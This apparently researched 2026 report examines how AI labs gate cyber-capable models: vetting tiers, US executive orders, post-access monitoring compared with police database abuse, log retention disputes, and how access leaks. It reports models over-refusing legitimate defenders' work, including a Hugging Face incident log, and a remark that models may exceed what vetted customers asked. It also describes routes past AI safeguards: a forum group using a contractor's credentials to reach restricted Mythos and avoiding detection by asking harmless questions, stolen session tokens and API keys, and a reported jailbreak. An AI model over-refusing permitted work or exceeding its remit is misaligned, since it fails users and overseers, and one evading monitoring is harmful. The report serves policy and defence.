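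Tiers for data give less control after access is granted than tiers for a model. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own servers, so they can filter each answer and end a member's access. Someone who has received a file from IBBIS keeps it and is then bound only by the agreement. The stricter checks at the start partly compensate for this. However, IBBIS is more independent, because it decides who may see the data and has no product to sell to the applicants.

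### Who got in, and who waited

Anthropic's restricted programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in two months, and OpenAI reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September. The members have found many flaws, as the section on vulnerability finders describes. In its August announcement, OpenAI chose to quote an early customer, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, who said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks.

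Nobody has yet shown that members suffer fewer break-ins than comparable non-members, which would be the best evidence of a benefit. A fair comparison would be hard because the companies admit organisations that already have strong security teams.

Some important defenders had to wait for access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect critical US systems, but in April 2026 it had no access to Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, was already using the model. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* contrasts CISA's lack of access with a group of outsiders who had reached the model without permission, a breach covered in the section on how access escapes the gate. The White House was working on a version for government agencies at the time. CISA's lack of access is hard to reconcile with Glasswing's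 purpose, but Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration, and it isn't publicly known which side caused the delay.

Models continued to refuse requests from defenders, including some who had joined a programme. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic said in the summer that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved users.

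Safeguards on AI models can hinder defenders in an emergency, as they did after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's staff wanted a model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The log was full of attack commands, so the safeguards on the commercial models they tried blocked the analysis. They switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days (Ondrejka, 2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*).

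Cory Ondrejka describes the wider problem as "access asymmetry", in which attackers use stolen accounts or leaked models while defenders have to go through approvals and audits. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he acknowledges its commercial interest in the access rules. He also concedes that verified access doesn't remove the danger, because an intruder can steal a defender's credentials.

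Tiers can solve Hugging Face's problem only for organisations that enrol in advance. Even Anthropic's fastest target, two days, is too slow for a company that has just found an intruder in its systems. A provider could reduce the delay with an emergency route for organisations that report an attack in progress, though attackers would try to use it by posing as victims.

### The "kingmakers" objection

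Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that selective access gives the two companies a new kind of power. Security firms used to compete through talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete for access to models, and the model makers decide who gets it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview before the June expansion. Axios also notes that the two companies benefit commercially, because they can sell their most powerful models while keeping dangerous abilities from the public.

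The objection is that the choices are arbitrary and that they concentrate power. Glasswing could be criticised as arbitrary because Anthropic picked the members and never published a full list, so an excluded firm could not tell why a competitor had got in. A security company in the programme could find flaws that its rivals missed and advertise that it had done so.

Anthropic replies that the restriction was temporary and that it has always meant to extend these defences to as many people as it safely can. Its October tiers support this claim. A company can now read what evidence it needs, apply, and reapply if it is rejected. Individual bug hunters can use Mythos models for defensive work, which they could not do in April. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

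OpenAI argues that giving defenders advanced models is worth the added risk of misuse, and describes its policy as "democratizing access". It gave individuals access earlier than Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, which should help organisations that could pass the checks but not afford heavy use.

These measures largely answer the complaint about arbitrary choices, at least for ordinary defensive work. They do less to limit the companies' power, because each company writes the criteria, applies them, hears the complaints and can change the terms. Credits don't change this, and they make more defenders dependent on the company that grants them. The problem is most serious in the top tier, where OpenAI hand-picked the first customers for GPT-6 Cyber much as Anthropic had picked Glasswing's.

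Competition somewhat limits each company's power over access. A firm that one company rejects can apply to the other, and open-weight models are available to everyone. An independent body could take over part of the decision, as IBBIS does for the protein data, but it would have to judge thousands of applicants quickly, while IBBIS handles requests for one specialised collection. A government could also decide who gets access, and in 2026 the US government moved some way towards doing so.

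### What the US government decides

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. Law firms' summaries agree that participation is voluntary. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models, and expressly creates no licensing regime. Under the framework it ordered, developers may ask officials whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

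Under the executive order, developers may work with the government to identify the trusted partners who get a model early, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. Participation is voluntary, and a company that took part would give officials a say in a list like Glasswing's. The order also directs agencies to expand state and local authorities' access to defensive AI tools, and the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

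Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on the government's own use of AI. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt new models faster and help protect them from foreign theft, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring adds that agencies must keep close partnerships with industry so that they can obtain the newest models quickly. This might prevent a repeat of the case in which an intelligence agency had Mythos and others in government did not, but it does not help a private company in Hugging Face's position.

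The White House finished a framework for testing AI models by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes voluntary pre-release tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The results could inform a company's decision to restrict a model, but they do not determine who may use it.

Neither the memorandum nor the testing framework therefore sets the rules for who can join a private programme. The government has had more influence by other means, such as the June export controls on two Anthropic models and its approval of the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials still help Anthropic vet individual organisations for its Specialized tier.

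Joint vetting lets a government check applicants against intelligence that no company holds. But it also makes access to a commercial product depend partly on an administration's view of the applicant. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid may meet every technical requirement and still worry about how the US government views its country. Anthropic has published what evidence such an applicant must supply, but the government's criteria are not public.

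## Monitoring after access is granted

Vetting only checks people when they apply. A police officer who passed every check may look up a former girlfriend's car three years later, and a reputable security firm may employ someone who uses its account to break into somebody else's network. Catching such misuse requires monitoring how people use a tool after they get access. Police forces have been trying to do this the longest, because their officers search databases about millions of people and the systems log what they look up.

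### From the log to the sanction

When an officer types a number plate into a camera network to see where a car has been, the audit log records the officer's account, the plate, the time and usually a stated reason, such as a case number. Software may compare the search with the officer's others and flag an odd pattern, such as forty searches for one plate. A supervisor then asks the officer to explain, and closes the matter, suspends the account or calls in investigators.

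Monitoring can fail at each step. The officer can invent a reason for a search, the software can miss a pattern of misuse, and the supervisor can ignore a flag or be the person who made the flagged searches. Investigators can still consult an unread log after a complaint, but by then the harm has usually happened.

### Minnesota's driver records

In 2012 a commission of the Minnesota legislature asked the state's Office of the Legislative Auditor to examine how the police used state databases. The resulting report, *Law Enforcement’s Use of State Databases* (2013), concentrates on a website that gave officers the photos, addresses and driving records of everyone with a Minnesota licence. The auditors interviewed officials, read the records of past investigations and analysed the website's log for the fiscal year 2012, when more than 11,000 police users made about 3.8 million queries.

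The auditors counted any use without a legally permitted purpose as misuse, even if the officer meant no harm. The state's own investigations had identified 88 people who misused the website that year, about 0.8% of users. Misuse appeared to be much more common in the log, where more than half of the users had searched for people with their own name or surname, or had searched disproportionately for one sex.

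The true number of misusers could be almost anywhere between those two figures. An officer with a common surname will look up namesakes in ordinary work, and an officer who mostly deals with male suspects will mostly search for men. The auditors therefore called these queries questionable and passed only 78 names to the state for further review, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Audit finds common misuse of Minnesota driver data* (2013). Other searches were harder to excuse, such as the 158 lookups of the same murder victim that 110 users made in one month.

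The state did review its 50 heaviest users each month, but the review missed an employee of the Department of Natural Resources who made about 19,000 queries over nearly five years, almost all of them about women. He averaged roughly 320 queries a month, about eleven times the average for 2012, but not enough to put him in the top 50. The warning sign was whom he searched for, and the review selected users only by how much they searched. Investigators discovered his searches only because somebody left a note on a colleague's vehicle.

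The state also had no written policy on sanctions and left them to local employers, which punished similar misuse very differently. Local governments had paid more than $1 million to settle with a former police officer who said that colleagues had repeatedly looked up her data.

The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor reported in April 2014 that the state had tightened controls on the system. Officers could reach the records only from dedicated police computers, had to state a purpose before viewing a photo, and had to pass a training course every two years. The state had begun random audits and obtained a tool to detect unusual patterns, though the state and local forces still had to write the rules for what counted as unusual. MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) reported that the state had disclosed only a handful of disciplinary cases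 for 2013 to 2015. That could mean that the new controls worked, or that forces rarely looked for misuse or punished it.

### Number-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an American company, runs more than 120,000 roadside cameras that record number plates about 20 billion times a month. About 7,000 police agencies can search the records. In August 2026 The Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted of using Flock or similar systems to spy on people, often girlfriends and former wives. The Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases within about a week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

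The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 197 incidents involving number-plate readers. The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over such cameras, and its list includes wrongful stops as well as deliberate misuse. In one extreme case, a police chief in Georgia allegedly tracked his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. In another, a grand jury in Texas indicted an officer accused of searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Restricting who holds an account does not always prevent indirect use. In another Georgia county, a deputy ran searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system.

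Flock Safety argues that these cases prove its safeguards work. Its *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) describes permanent logs that officers cannot erase and that have helped investigators identify abusers. It calls reported misuse rare, given more than 140,000 active users a month. The company is right that the logs have been valuable as evidence, since several forces found abusers by auditing them.

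The claim that misuse is rare is much weaker, because the count covers only people who were caught. If Flock's users broke the rules at the rate Minnesota detected in 2012, about 1,100 of them would do so every year. The comparison is rough, since Minnesota counted minor breaches and its website held different information, but it shows that a great deal of misuse could go unnoticed even if there are only 50 or 200 known cases. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that campaigns against Flock, says that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether its audits catch 95% of them or 5%. A police force could estimate how much its audit catches by having a few officers run fake personal searches and counting how many are flagged.

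Outsiders uncovered some of the abuse. A Louisiana sheriff's office fired a deputy after a reporter asked about him. The office found that he had searched for his former fiancée's licence plate thousands of times over several years. In Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to a city's camera data. Such requests may now reveal less, because Flock Safety lets agencies remove the search reason and case number from the logs they release.

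### What counts as a reason

A reason field is meant to make officers think before searching and to give reviewers something to check. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained the reasons officers entered for 230,000 searches over two years. Nearly a third were "cj", "stolen" or "inv". One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool to block forbidden searches, such as abortion-related searches of data from Illinois. The ACLU says that officers soon discovered that the system would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason for a search. Flock then replaced the open text box with a list of offences. The list makes the log easier to analyse, but it also lets a dishonest officer see which answers are acceptable.

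Case numbers are better because a reviewer can compare them with the case file, but someone has to make the comparison. The police department in Evansville, Indiana, used Clearview AI's face search, which required a case number for each search. In March 2024, while preparing to renew its contract, the department audited its officers' use and found that one had run far more searches than his work could explain. ID Tech Wire reports that he had entered real case numbers to cover personal searches, so software that only checked whether a number existed would have accepted them all.

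The photos an Evansville police officer used in his searches exposed his misconduct. Legitimate searches there usually start from a security camera picture or a live one, but his photos came mostly from social media, according to the police chief's statement in City-County Observer's *EPD Chief Phillip Smith Accepts Officer Resignation for Misconduct*. The chief suspended him without pay for 21 days, and he resigned. The case shows that a thorough log can reveal when the stated reason for a search is false. However, the department found the searches during an audit for a contract renewal, so they might have gone unnoticed for longer if the contract had run for another year.

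Some searches are contested even when the stated reason is true. The Institute for Justice lists the case of a Texas deputy who searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion. An audit for personal motives would not flag this search, because the deputy was acting in an official capacity. Whether to allow such searches is a question for lawmakers.

### How much checking catches an abuser

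Random checks are cheap and work well against persistent abuse. Suppose that a supervisor picks 1% of all searches at random and asks the officers to justify them from the case files. If an officer has made *n* personal searches, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an independent reviewer checks a random 1% of searches, the chance of checking at least one of a user's searches is 1% for a single search, about 10% for ten, 81% for 165 and over 99% for 600. An officer in Deer Park, Texas, allegedly searched for one license plate 165 times over several months, and the figure for the Georgia police chief is roughly 600. Even this light checking would probably have caught both.

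A violent officer may need to look up a former partner's address only once. A random check will almost certainly miss that search, and automatic flags based on repetition will miss it too. The system has to stop the search in advance, for example by requiring a second officer's approval, or rely on officers' fear that theirs will be the one search in a hundred that is checked.

The reviewer's independence matters as much as the number of checks. In some towns the police chief runs the Flock account, and several of the known abusers were chiefs. However, Minnesota's auditors recommended that chiefs do more of the monitoring, because they know their officers' schedules and duties well enough to recognise a search that doesn't fit. A force therefore needs both a supervisor who knows the work and an outsider who can check the supervisor.

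### Whether monitoring changes behaviour

The clearest evidence that officers respond to scrutiny comes from Minnesota. Queries on the driver website fell steeply in August 2011, when the state warned local forces about misuse. The auditors thought that officers might have stopped misusing the site, become reluctant to use it even for proper purposes, or both, but they could not tell which from the log. The effect was limited, since the auditors found that more than half of users made questionable queries in a year that fell almost entirely after the warning.

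Reason fields and automatic audits differ from general warnings, and there is little evidence on whether either deters misuse. In April 2026, Flock announced Audit Assistance, an automatic review that looks for signs such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of activity at night. The company says that agencies identified more misuse after it arrived, and dozens of the incidents in the Institute for Justice's list date from July to September. More detection is good, but it doesn't show that officers misuse the system less. Press coverage of the scandal also prompted many forces to check their logs in those months.

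Better evidence may come soon. Only about a third of Flock's agencies had switched on the automatic review while it was optional. In August the company said it would make the review compulsory and require a case number for every search, and Fortune (2026) gives the deadline as 1 January. Researchers could then compare agencies that had the review early with those that got it late. They would need to measure misuse the same way in both groups, perhaps with the kind of random check described above, because the number of flags would rise wherever the software was new.

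Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said the company had not made the features compulsory earlier because it expected local officials to do so. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project replied that the system should have required case numbers from the start and that the law should require them everywhere. He also advised scepticism about the automatic review until someone tests it. Flock will not reveal the review's criteria because it says abusers would learn to avoid them. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but an independent tester could examine them in confidence.

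Reports differ on whether Flock has committed to automatic suspension. Fortune describes a system that locks an officer out until an internal review, while The Philadelphia Inquirer says the company was still considering it.

### What AI companies keep

Flock now deletes plate records after seven days by default, down from 30, but keeps its audit logs permanently. It can do both because a log entry records only who searched for what. Plate records reveal where ordinary people have been, so deleting them quickly protects those people, as does keeping the logs.

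The record of a security tester's work with an AI model includes the client's source code, passwords and unfixed security flaws. The AI company needs this record to detect misuse, but a thief could use the same record to attack the client.

Customers with sensitive work have often asked for zero data retention, under which the provider analyses each request as it arrives and then discards it. Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models in June 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5. It now deletes data from these models after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged the data or the law requires keeping it.

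Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why monitoring requires records of past use. Sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so the company has to compare requests over time. It also needs a history of a customer's normal activity to notice when a thief is using that customer's login. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 supports this argument. The operators had divided their attacks into harmless-looking tasks, and Anthropic needed records to trace the extent of the operation and ban the accounts, which took about ten days.

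OpenAI added another kind of monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests high-risk work, and that the company also watches for rule-breaking by the model. Watching the model is sensible given earlier incidents, because a model that goes beyond what a vetted customer asked can cause harm through that customer's account.

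The public learns little about the results of this monitoring. Both companies describe individual cases, and OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on a campaign to copy its models. Anthropic has published totals of banned accounts, but they cover all its users. Neither company gives a figure for its verified security users, which leaves the same gap as in the police data. PimEyes, by contrast, has given a count of blocked accounts.

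### Secrets that clients do not want stored

A firm that tests a bank's defences usually promises not to share what it finds. If an AI company keeps the firm's sessions, the firm may have to name that company to its clients and change its contracts. Banks, law firms and hospitals also have to follow rules about who may read certain records. Many customers told Anthropic that they understood why it wanted the data but could not use its models on those terms.

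In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests while preserving zero data retention, and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined signal. This keeps customers' secrets from OpenAI's staff, but staff who cannot read a session have less information for deciding whether an alarm is false, and presumably have to ask the customer.

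### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic announced its own solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 companies, including several of the largest US banks. It works as follows:

1. The records of the customer's activity go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this activity for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen logins.
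3. The software sends any alarm to the customer, whose own staff review it. No Anthropic employee has to read the data.

Customers can adopt the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

This arrangement works well when an honest company has a dishonest employee, or when a thief has stolen an employee's login. The company's own security staff know who is working on which project. They can also question the employee, which Anthropic's reviewers could not easily do.

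Sending alarms to the customer works far less well when the customer is dishonest. If a criminal group has passed the vetting as a security firm, the alarm goes to the criminals. Flock has a similar weakness where the police chief runs the account. Anthropic's announcement does not explain whether the company also acts on an alarm, or what happens when a customer ignores one. Some customers will ignore alarms, if only because they lack staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they must now staff the alert queue themselves. Most police agencies left Flock's automatic review switched off while it was optional.

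Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so for those customers Anthropic temporarily lacks the stored history it had described as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. It evidently judged that the risk from large, established customers was small enough to accept for a few months.

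### The dispute over Daybreak Blue

Keeping records to detect misuse is easier to justify than using them to train a model. OpenAI trains its models on individuals' chats unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For members of Daybreak, however, the strict login setting also switched off training on their data.

In late October 2026 OpenAI emailed members to say that from 29 November it would start using Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse", even if members had turned training off. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* ("OpenAI trains on Daybreak Blue sessions"), notes that business customers were exempt and that the rules on zero data retention stayed the same.

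Security researchers objected loudly because their sessions can contain unrepaired flaws, often in a client's software, and a researcher who has promised secrecy can't hand over those details as training material. Some also feared that OpenAI would use their methods to build competing products. Johnson reports that mathematicians were similarly asking at the time whether their work with OpenAI's models had helped the company solve the same problems.

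OpenAI sent a second email promising that members could exclude their Daybreak sessions from training. It would still use sessions that a security check had flagged, but only for safety purposes. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that the company did not intend to train on defenders' work and had only meant to clarify that it could use data from high-risk activity to prevent abuse.

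That explanation fits the second email better than the first, in which improving the models was the stated purpose and safeguards were one part of it. The safety argument is reasonable, because a classifier needs examples of both penetration tests and break-ins to tell them apart, and vetted professionals produce the best examples of legitimate work. But the company could ask for volunteers or pay for the examples, as other companies do when they need expert data.

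Cornelißen concludes that a privacy setting is worth little if the provider can override it for one product. He also objects that members must now find and use an opt-out to regain protection they previously had automatically, and he advises them to keep clients' unpublished flaws out of their sessions until they do. Professionals can also move their work to a business account, but independent researchers often don't have one, so the people with the fewest ways into these programmes were also the ones whose data OpenAI proposed to use.

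## How access escapes the gate

The gates described so far apply to people who go through the provider. Others borrow or steal someone else's access, copy the software, or use a tool that has no gate.

| Route | Gate it avoids | What may still limit the user |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's or contractor's access | Vetting and access tiers, because the person never applies | Monitoring of the supplier's systems |
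| A stolen or resold account or key | Identity checks and regional limits | Request filters, unless the account had a higher tier |
| A cracked copy of a program | Vetting at the point of sale | Removal of the servers that the copy needs |
| A free substitute | All of the provider's gates | The substitute's own ability |

### A contractor's way into Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to the members of Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model the day it was announced. Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, citing documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

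The group met in a Discord channel for people who collect information about unreleased AI models. One member had valid credentials through work for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined these with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI, and worked out where to find the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) calls the techniques ordinary and well known.

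Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's member organisations with care, but the contractor's employee did not get access through Glasswing. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* explains that a small number of outside vendors help Anthropic develop its models.

The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it had access to Mythos. Evidence of what it did with the model is weaker, because Bloomberg's source evidently knew the group well and had reason to present it kindly. The source said that the group had used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, and the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice. The members described their motive as curiosity, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The source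 also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

If the account is true, the group evaded monitoring by asking harmless questions. A monitor that looks for attacks will not detect an unauthorised person who isn't attacking anything, so the provider also has to check who is logging in, and from where.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, says the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic cut it off. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, found "no good excuse" for the lapse. The public learned of the breach from a journalist,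 so Anthropic either had not noticed the group or had not disclosed it.

An earlier leak had revealed the model's existence, when Anthropic left details of it in a database that anyone could open. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. If each of 2,000 people had the 0.1% yearly chance of going bad that the section on access tiers used as an illustration, the chance of at least one case in a year would be about 86%, which supports his view. But the person who let the group in did not work for a member company, so a provider that counts only its customers' staff will underestimate the risk.

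The June expansion to 150 more organisations, in 15 countries according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), created more ways for access to leak. In October, Anthropic introduced device and network rules for its upper tiers. These rules apply to customers, and similar rules for vendors would have addressed the April breach more directly.

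### The suspicion of Chinese access

The case came up again in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish how officials had learned of the suspected access, which organisation was involved or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about the export controls.

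Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports instead that officials thought the group had used the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. Access to Mythos would mean that somebody had got past the vetting, whereas a jailbreak of Fable 5 would mean that the filters on a public model had failed. Nobody has published evidence for either version, or for a link to the Discord group. Lindner's remark in April that China must already have breached Mythos was a guess based on how easily the hobbyists had got in.

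### The market in stolen accounts

Most people who get around access controls want a cheap or anonymous account on an ordinary commercial model rather than access to Mythos. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes months of research by Okta, a company that sells login security. Sellers offer access at 70% to 90% below the normal price. Some steal accounts, and others open large numbers of fake ones to collect the free credits that cloud companies give new customers.

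After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without logging in. Okta examined a collection of stolen data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of working tokens for major technology and AI services, along with dozens of working API keys.

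The owner of a stolen account pays for the thief's use. One software architect received a bill for $25,000, and one organisation lost nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. Poison Claude, a reseller that relied on free credits, had nearly 900 active users. Okta learned that number because the operators had misconfigured their service.

Much of the demand comes from people the providers exclude. Anthropic bars users in China, but *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes startups, researchers and enthusiasts who get in anyway, and Chinese social media filled with impressions of Fable 5 as soon as Anthropic released it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, the researcher Zilan Qian found resellers trading openly on GitHub and the shopping site Taobao. They keep prices low by using stolen credentials,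 secretly substituting a cheaper model, and selling customers' prompts and the answers as training data. A customer in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* calls such a reseller a "lifeline" and knows about the risk to his data. Most buyers are probably like him, developers who want a good model and can't get it legitimately.

A thief who uses an ordinary stolen account avoids the identity check and the regional ban, but the default safeguards still apply to every request, and the account does not give access to Mythos. A stolen account in a trusted access programme would be much more valuable, which explains why OpenAI and Anthropic now require stronger logins for those programmes. Okta has not yet seen passkeys in any of the fake sign-up campaigns it tracks. But a passkey protects only the login, so a thief who takes the session token afterwards can still use the account until the session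 ends.

Resale also weakens monitoring. A reseller sends many customers' requests through the same accounts and may spread one customer's requests over several, so the provider cannot easily tell which requests belong to one attacker. If an account was stolen, investigators who trace its logs find the owner rather than the attacker.

### Attacks run on other people's keys

Anthropic published a long account of misuse on 10 September 2026, covering operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show that a stolen key gives a criminal something to sell, computing that someone else pays for, and a false trail that leads to the victim.

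- A single French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. It targeted 42 organisations, among them European political parties and media, and got inside at least 14. From one platform the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.
- Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys from several victims. They used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.
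- A Russian-speaking group stole keys from an AI vendor that evaluates models. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed.
- Another group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly ran on a different model. Its software stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

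In all of these thefts the keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic says nobody broke into its own. It can therefore protect the keys only indirectly, for example by making them expire. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one key for three weeks, but it would have stopped working within a week under the seven-day limit in Anthropic's cyber programme. That limit would help less against the fake reseller, whose software stayed on the victim's computer and collected each new login.

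The criminals who attacked the thirty companies and the hobbyists in the Discord group both targeted firms that have early access because they evaluate models or supply AI developers. Only the hobbyists succeeded, most likely because they had an insider.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used its Fable or Mythos models. The hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the only misuse it found of the stronger class was one case of copying, discussed below under substitutes. This is some evidence that the gates around the strongest models have worked, but it covers only cases that Anthropic detected and chose to publish, and the company describes them as its most notable cases, not a full count. The default safeguards did not stop the activist from breaking into 14 organisations with models that anyone can buy.

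### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cancel a stolen key, but a vendor has no such control over a program that customers install on their own computers. The most complete record of an attempt to recover leaked copies of such software concerns Cobalt Strike, the program that imitates an intruder.

Fortra, the American company that has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, vets buyers before selling them a licence, which costs several thousand dollars a year per user. Criminals avoid the vetting by using cracked copies with the licence check removed. In 2022 Google's researchers found cracked copies of 34 releases. The cracked version was usually at least one release behind the one on sale, so Google could publish detection rules that would catch criminals without disturbing most paying customers.

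Microsoft linked ransomware that criminals had spread with cracked copies of Fortra's software to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which hospitals share security information, to disrupt the criminals' servers by seizing internet addresses and asking hosting companies to take servers offline. Their case rested partly on copyright, because a cracked copy infringes the software owner's rights.

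In June 2024, police followed with Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led. Over one week, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them (86%).

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% over two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between finding a server and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

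### How far the 80% can be trusted

Fortra gave the percentage without the counts behind it. An intruder who uses Cobalt Strike needs a control server that the infected computers can contact, and security companies find these servers by scanning the internet for their characteristic responses. A count based on these scans leaves out cracked copies stored on criminals' disks and well-disguised servers. Some of the fall may therefore come from better hiding, which the crackdown itself would encourage.

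Faster removal can also lower the count without any change in how often criminals use the program. The number of servers online at one moment is roughly

servers online = new servers per week × average weeks online

Suppose criminals set up 100 servers a week and each lasts five weeks. A scan would find about 500. If each lasted only one week, the scan would find about 100, a fall of 80%, even though criminals were setting up as many as before. Defenders would still have gained something, since an intruder who loses a server after a week has to rebuild and may lose contact with the victims, but "80% fewer copies" would misdescribe that gain. Without Fortra's data, outsiders can't tell how much of the reported fall comes from servers lasting less time and how much from less use.

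Some attackers moved to other tools, starting before the court order. Microsoft reported in August 2022 that criminals and state-backed groups were adopting Sliver, a free program for the same purpose. That autumn, cracked copies of Brute Ratel, a commercial rival, began to circulate. In 2025 researchers found criminals using AdaptixC2, another free program. But Cobalt Strike was still the most common attack simulator in 2024, according to Recorded Future, a company that tracks servers running these tools.

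Vetting buyers has since failed elsewhere too. In July 2025 the security company Elastic reported that criminals were using Shellter Elite, a commercial program that helps testers get past antivirus software. Its maker, which had vetted buyers since 2023, said a recent customer had leaked the copy. In September the security company Straiker reported on Villager, a free attack tool from a Chinese group that uses AI models to plan its steps. Users had downloaded it about 10,000 times within two months.

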